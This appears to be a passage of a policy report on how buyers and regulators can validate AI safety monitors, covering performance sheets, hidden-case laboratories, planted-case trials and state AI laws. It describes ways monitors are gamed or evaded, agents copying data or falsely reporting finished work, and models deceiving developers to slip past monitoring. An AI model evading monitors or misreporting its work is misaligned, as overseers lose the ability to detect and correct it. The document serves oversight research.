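In 2024 Epic released free software to make local testing easier. According to Axios' *Epic releases first open-source tool to test, monitor AI models*, the software automates the slowest part, collecting the data and matching it to the model's predictions. A dashboard shows results for different groups of patients. Epic says the software works with any predictive model built into a hospital's records, including those from other companies. The first version could not test generative AI.

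Testing may have become more common among customers of Epic, the leading record vendor. In the survey, the share of these hospitals that tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 69% in 2023 to 80% in 2024, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 45% to 64%. Among other vendors' customers, the shares went from 53% to 52% for accuracy and from 42% to 45% for bias. But the 2024 survey ran from April, before Epic released the software, to September, so few hospitals had much time to use it. The mix of hospitals that responded also differed between the two years. Duke Health and University of Wisconsin Health planned to study local testing with the software, which should provide better evidence.

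If this software had existed in 2017, large hospitals could have tested the sepsis model at much lower cost. They might still have missed the problem if the software used Epic's original label by default, because the dashboard might then have shown a reassuring AUROC at every hospital. A buyer who uses a vendor's testing software should therefore choose the label and the time window independently of the vendor.

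### Plans for assurance laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, backed another solution, a national network of assurance laboratories that would test algorithms for everyone. Senior officials at ONC and the FDA supported the idea, according to an article republished by UC San Diego in 2024. The network would suit small hospitals, which can't easily collect enough cases on their own. The English retinopathy platform shows that central testing of commercial products is possible.

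It is unclear whether these laboratories have published any test of a product, and they should be counted only as a hope until they produce results. In March 2026 Joyce and colleagues described CHAI's work as principles, checklists and guidance, some of it on responsible use and issued with the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. They also found that health systems had no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when using clinical AI.

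A laboratory with data from several hospitals would probably have caught the first sepsis model's low average accuracy, but it could not have predicted the model's accuracy at an individual hospital, because it varied too much from one hospital to the next. Christopher Longhurst, then chief medical officer at UC San Diego Health, called national laboratories "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason. He estimated informally that the algorithm accounted for only 20% or 30% of the benefit from his hospitals' own sepsis alert, COMPOSER, and that local factors such as staff training accounted for the rest.

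Longhurst also proposed that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, should require hospitals that use AI to have committees that review its results. Such a rule would reach hospitals that do not test voluntarily. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to oversee the organisations that build and deploy these models, rather than each model, but warn that this could shut out less digitally advanced hospitals. Their concern is realistic, because independent and remote hospitals already tested least in the survey.

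### Reporting standards

TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. It updates the 2015 TRIPOD checklist to cover machine learning. The items include the definition of the outcome and how and when researchers assessed it. Reporting these for Epic's first model would have revealed that Epic used billing codes to label sepsis and dated its onset to a clinician's intervention.

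The original checklist existed when hospitals began installing the model, but it did not help them because these standards apply to research papers, and Epic gave its accuracy figures directly to customers. Journals can require a complete report before publishing a study, but they have no influence over sales material. Hospitals do, and could refuse to buy a model until the vendor supplies a report that follows the checklist.

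## Disclosure and validation schemes for AI monitors

A company that buys an AI monitor needs to know how much harm it misses, how many false alarms it raises, which activity it never checks, and what people do with its alerts. Seven schemes could provide some of this information, but none provides all four parts.

| Scheme | Who does the work | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
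|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published performance sheet | The seller | Unsuitable labels, thresholds and test data | False or hand-picked figures | Small, if the seller has already run the tests |
| Contractual right to test and publish | The buyer, or researchers it names | Poor results on the buyer's own cases | Monitors that nobody buys | Negotiation and testing staff |
| Confidential access for outside reviewers | An outside body working with the developer | Unmonitored activity, unread alerts, unpublished failures | Anything outside the agreed scope | Reviewers' time and computing |
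| Neutral platform with hidden test cases | An independent laboratory | Scores inflated by familiar test data | Each buyer's false alarm rate | New cases for every round |
| Silent trial | Each buyer | Too many false alarms | Most missed cases | Reviewers' time at every buyer |
| Error and incident reporting | Sellers and developers | Failures that appear after installation | Failures that nobody notices | Investigations |
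| Penalties for unsupported claims | Regulators and courts | Figures without evidence behind them | Weak monitors whose sellers claim nothing | Enforcement staff |

A buyer who can afford only one of these should choose the silent trial. It needs no regulator and little help from the vendor, and it measures false alarms on the buyer's own traffic. Microsoft and AWS already tell customers to test on their own data, which means the customers pay for the testing.

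### Contents of a performance sheet

A performance sheet is the seller's report of how it tested the monitor and the results, similar to the model cards for predictive tools in US health records. The table lists what the sheet should contain, with example entries for a fictional AI agent monitor.

| Item | Example entry | Why the buyer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Two reviewers agreed that the agent tried to copy data without permission | Other labels may count harmless attempts or miss real harm |
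| Unit of count | Whole sessions, averaging 40 steps | A false alarm rate per step looks much lower |
| Base rate | 120 harmful sessions out of 6,000 in the test; about 10 in a million in live use | PPV depends on it |
| Threshold | 0.70, the default; it flagged 108 of the 120 harmful sessions and 6 of the 5,880 harmless ones | The results apply only to this setting |
| False alerts per day | About 1,000 for a service with a million sessions a day | It determines how many reviewers the buyer must employ |
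| Test-data source | Harmless sessions from two customers, recorded after training ended; harmful ones written by contractors | Familiar data inflates scores |
| Exclusions | Sessions with images or more than 200 steps, 4% of the total | Nobody has tested the monitor on these |
| Version and date | Version 4.2, October 2026 | An update can change every figure |

The counts are more useful than percentages alone because they show how uncertain each result is. Six false flags in 5,880 harmless sessions are consistent with a rate of about 370 to 2,200 false alerts per million such sessions, so the buyer might need twice as many reviewers as it had planned.

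A seller could fill in every line of a disclosure sheet truthfully and still mislead buyers by trying a dozen test sets and reporting only the best result. Requiring the seller to publish the label, threshold and data source before running the test would make this harder. Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse to fill in the sheet, because the sheet contains no model weights and no examples of attacks that got past the monitor.

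New York's original RAISE bill would have required developers of the most capable models to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not include this requirement.

### Rights to test and confidential access

Guardrail researchers have had accounts suspended and have faced terms of service that may forbid publication. A contractual right to test would remove both obstacles by letting the buyer, or researchers it chooses, send harmful test cases and publish the results under the product's name. The seller could reasonably ask for a few weeks to fix a weakness before publication, and the buyer could reasonably ask the seller to promise not to train on the buyer's test cases.

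Neither California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, nor New York's RAISE Act gives this right to customers, so customers have to negotiate it. A government department or a large bank might succeed, but a small company that accepts standard terms online has little chance. A refusal is some evidence that the seller expects poor results, since such sellers have the most reason to refuse.

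Nobody buys the monitors that developers run on their own internal agents, so outsiders need permission to examine them. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and training processes. Part of their work concerns catching bad behaviour when it happens.

Safety researchers think this falls far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors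 must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

These limits could hide the failures that confidential access is most useful for finding. The employees who handle alerts know whether anyone reads the alerts and which systems the monitor does not cover. OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

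OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessment helps validate safety claims and protects against blind spots. Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI reviews assessors' drafts only to keep out proprietary or risky information, and that it pays assessors in money or subsidised computing, whatever their conclusions.

Thorough reviews can be expensive. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI supplied the credits free. METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, and the two models might overlook the same things.

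Another difficulty is that reviewers may see a great deal and still publish nothing that readers can check, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up. A developer and its reviewers could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand to publish figures such as the share of activity the monitor checks and the number of planted cases it misses, whatever the results.

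### A neutral platform with hidden cases

On a neutral platform, an independent laboratory runs every seller's monitor on the same secret cases and publishes the results by product name, as researchers did with retinopathy software in London. Those researchers ran the software offline, but most closed guardrails run on the seller's own servers, so a laboratory has to send the seller its secret cases. The seller could store those cases and train on them, which would inflate its next score.

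The laboratory can check for this kind of test leakage by splitting 600 harmful cases at random into two halves. It sends one half in the first year and both halves to the updated monitor in the second. The halves were about equally difficult at the start, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five percentage points. If the monitor catches 97% of the old cases and 85% of the new ones, the seller has probably trained on the old ones, and 85% is the better estimate of its detection rate. The seller has then seen both halves, so the laboratory must write more cases for the third year.

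A seller might also recognise the laboratory's account and lower the threshold for it, so that the monitor catches more harmful cases. The laboratory should therefore use ordinary accounts and include many harmless cases, on which a lower threshold would cause more false alarms.

California has taken a step towards laboratories of this kind with SB 813, a 2026 law under which the state will designate "independent verification organisations". Its purpose is to evaluate independently whether safeguards perform as intended, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, which names the organisation Fathom as the bill's sponsor. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the law does not require hidden cases or published scores.

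OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion law, AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both. It argued that California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called a draft of AB 1405 premature because it lacked objective standards, and warned that a register without them would "breed distrust".

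The lack of standards is a serious objection to auditing a company's safety as a whole. It is a weaker objection to auditing a monitor, because testers can count its misses and false alarms once they agree on a label. For deception monitors, however, researchers have not found a reliable label.

### A validation design with planted cases

A buyer can learn more from a silent trial by planting test cases and checking a random sample of unflagged sessions. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, expects about ten to be harmful, and wants to know whether a monitor catches agents that copy confidential data to an outside address.

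The company runs the monitor silently for 30 days. Each day, testers add ten sessions in which an agent makes such a copy, for a total of 300. The data are fake and the company controls the address, so a missed case does no damage. Only the testers know which sessions they planted.

If the monitor flags all 300, its true miss rate could still be above zero. With a miss rate of p and independent cases, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

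(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no misses in 300 cases, the limit is about 1%. If the monitor missed more than 1% of such cases, it would have less than a 1 in 20 chance of catching all 300. One miss would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and five would raise it to about 3.5%.

The result applies only to the kinds of cases the testers planted. If they instead divide the 300 equally among six kinds of harm and see no misses, the limit for each kind is about 6%. The cases must also differ. If the testers write ten versions each of 30 cases, a monitor that catches one version will probably catch the other nine, so the 300 may provide little more evidence than 30 cases, for which the limit is about 10%.

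#### Reading unflagged sessions

People then read a random sample of the real sessions that the monitor did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find nothing harmful, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the share of harmful sessions. With a million sessions a day, there could still be up to 1,000 harmful ones daily, and the company expected ten. Reading 3,000 sessions at five minutes each takes 250 hours.

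The sample therefore can't confirm that the monitor catches rare harms, but it can reveal common ones that nobody thought to plant. If agents falsely report finished work in one session in 200 and the monitor misses it, the readers should find about 15 examples.

The company can look harder where it expects misses. Suppose that readers take one day's unflagged sessions and check 1,000 of the 10,000 with the highest scores, plus 2,000 of the remaining 989,000. To estimate the total, they scale up each group separately:

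missed sessions ≈ sum over groups of (harmful sessions found × group size / sessions read)

Finding two harmful sessions in the first group and none in the second would suggest that the monitor missed about 20 that day, already more than the ten harmful sessions the company expected. But the second group could still contain nearly 1,500. High scores also help find missed harm only if it tends to score higher than harmless sessions, which a buyer cannot assume.

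#### Following planted cases to a human verdict

A silent trial cannot test how people handle alerts, because nobody acts on the alerts during the trial. Once the monitor is in use, the testers can plant another 300 cases and follow each one to its final outcome. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Cases remaining |
|---|---|
| Planted | 300 |
| Reached the monitor | 285 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 270 |
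| Passed on by an automated filter | 255 |
| Read by a person within a day | 240 |
| Judged harmful | 228 |

The monitor flagged 95% of the cases it received, and the seller could truthfully advertise that figure, but the company caught 76% of cases overall. The company could fix the loss at the first stage by connecting the monitor to more systems, and the loss before human review by hiring more reviewers or reducing false alarms. Improving the monitor's 95% rate would not fix either loss.

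Ten planted cases a day would roughly double the number of harmful sessions. The company must leave them out when it calculates PPV, or the monitor will look about twice as precise as it is.

#### How planted cases differ from real ones

Testers can plant only harms they have thought of. If they copy past incidents, they draw on cases that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to detect than the rest. They also tend to write clear-cut cases so that nobody can dispute the label, but real harm may be ambiguous or spread over many innocent-looking steps.

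Planted cases also differ from real attacks in behaviour. A real attacker who is blocked will reword the attempt and try again, but a scripted case usually stops. An agent that testers have told to steal data may do it more openly than one pursuing its own aim. If a language model wrote the planted cases, they may share a style that the monitor learns to recognise.

One check is to mix planted sessions with confirmed real ones and ask reviewers to tell them apart. If they succeed much more than half the time, the planted sessions need to be more realistic. Even if reviewers fail, software may still detect a difference, as Fomin's classifier did between datasets.

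Sellers can exploit planted cases too. A seller that knows the test dates could lower the monitor's threshold during the test, so the company should compare the number of flags per day before, during and after the test. After the test, the company should also assume that a seller that processes the sessions on its own servers has seen the planted cases.

### Incident reports and penalties

Between tests, sellers could tell customers whenever they changed a threshold or found a type of attack that gets through. This would help every customer of a shared guardrail, but sellers may fear that it would also help attackers find weaknesses.

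California and New York have a narrower reporting requirement, under which developers of the most capable models must tell the state about "critical safety incidents". These include cases, outside tests designed to provoke such behavior, where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The other types involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which the laws define as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. A guardrail could miss thousands of harmful requests without any reportable incident. Break-ins to other organisations' systems, like those Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, may not count either if nobody is hurt and the losses are below $1 billion.

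Incident totals are also hard to interpret, because a developer with a better monitor will discover more incidents. A low total could mean that few incidents occurred or that the developer failed to detect them. Buyers will not see the individual reports, which California and New York exempt from their public records laws. California is due to publish its first anonymised summary by January 1, 2027, and New York by January 1, 2028.

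Penalties work best against unsupported figures. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, but exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that honestly reported a high score from an easy test would therefore probably avoid a penalty. The FTC's order against the AI-detector company Workado suits this problem better because it requires the company to have reliable evidence for its accuracy claims.

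In New York the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first violation would cost at most 0.2% of revenue. A seller can also avoid the risk of a penalty by publishing no figures. Penalties would therefore be more useful if sellers also had to publish a performance sheet.

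Enforcement also depends on someone discovering that a claim is false. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that, without required third-party verification, the state may enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes an AI policy report commissioned by California's governor, which says that "transparency alone is insufficient" and cites the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding.

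### Law and voluntary codes in December 2026

Most of these rules cover companies that develop powerful models. A company that sells only guardrails falls outside most of them, though ordinary consumer law still applies to its advertising.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary | Required of companies that sign, with two exemptions |
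| California SB 53 | In force | Developers must disclose their use of it |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developers must disclose their use of it |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed July 2026 | Yearly independent audits |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; criteria for verifiers due by 2028 | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026; register of auditors due by 2029 | Sets rules for auditors |

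The EU code helps developers comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may instead show compliance in other ways, and enforcement starts on August 2, 2026. The code's safety chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". Under *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Those safeguards would include a classifier that a developer runs on its own model.

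Technology's Legal Edge reports that the drafters discussed dropping independent external evaluation, but the final code made it mandatory. A company can avoid it by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it cannot appoint a qualified evaluator, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Similarity depends partly on benchmark results, which would be weak grounds for skipping a test of the monitor because two models with similar scores can have very different monitors.

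California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess whether safeguards against catastrophic risk are effective. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can.

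California's law requires developers to disclose whether anyone outside the company has tested their safeguards, but does not require them to arrange a test or publish a monitor's error rates. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same requirements on these points, but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to Davis Polk.

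California and New York both considered compulsory audits. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required them every year, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis of *SB 53*. New York's bill originally required audits too, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

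Illinois went further by requiring large AI companies to have independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes these as audits of safety practices. Such an audit could expose a developer that had failed to run a monitor it promised. But an auditor could also confirm that the monitor was running without measuring how much it misses, so the audits' value for validating monitors will depend on whether auditors test how well the monitors work.

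The final text of California's SB 813, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates licensed verifiers but does not require anyone to hire one or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system. Verifiers may accept payment at market rates from the companies they assess, as long as it does not depend on the result. Their yearly reports to the state must cover their methods, funding and governance, but need not include their findings. A buyer might therefore learn how a verifier tests monitors without seeing how any monitor scored.

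An earlier version of the bill would have given developers a stronger incentive to seek certification. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that the developer of a model certified by an approved body took reasonable care, unless the injured person showed otherwise. This would also have encouraged developers to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

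From 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered people from auditing the controls that companies need to comply with state law. This probably doesn't apply to researchers who test a guardrail for their own study. The law's independence rules became weaker as it passed through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, while the final one bars this only during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors will pay yearly registration fees. An earlier version capped these fees at the reasonable administrative costs, according to the California Legislature's analysis of *AB 1405*.

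Federal legislation had stalled as of September 2026, and MLex (2026) expected other states to follow California. In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will pursue it through its 2027 presidency of the G20, so it does not yet impose any duties.
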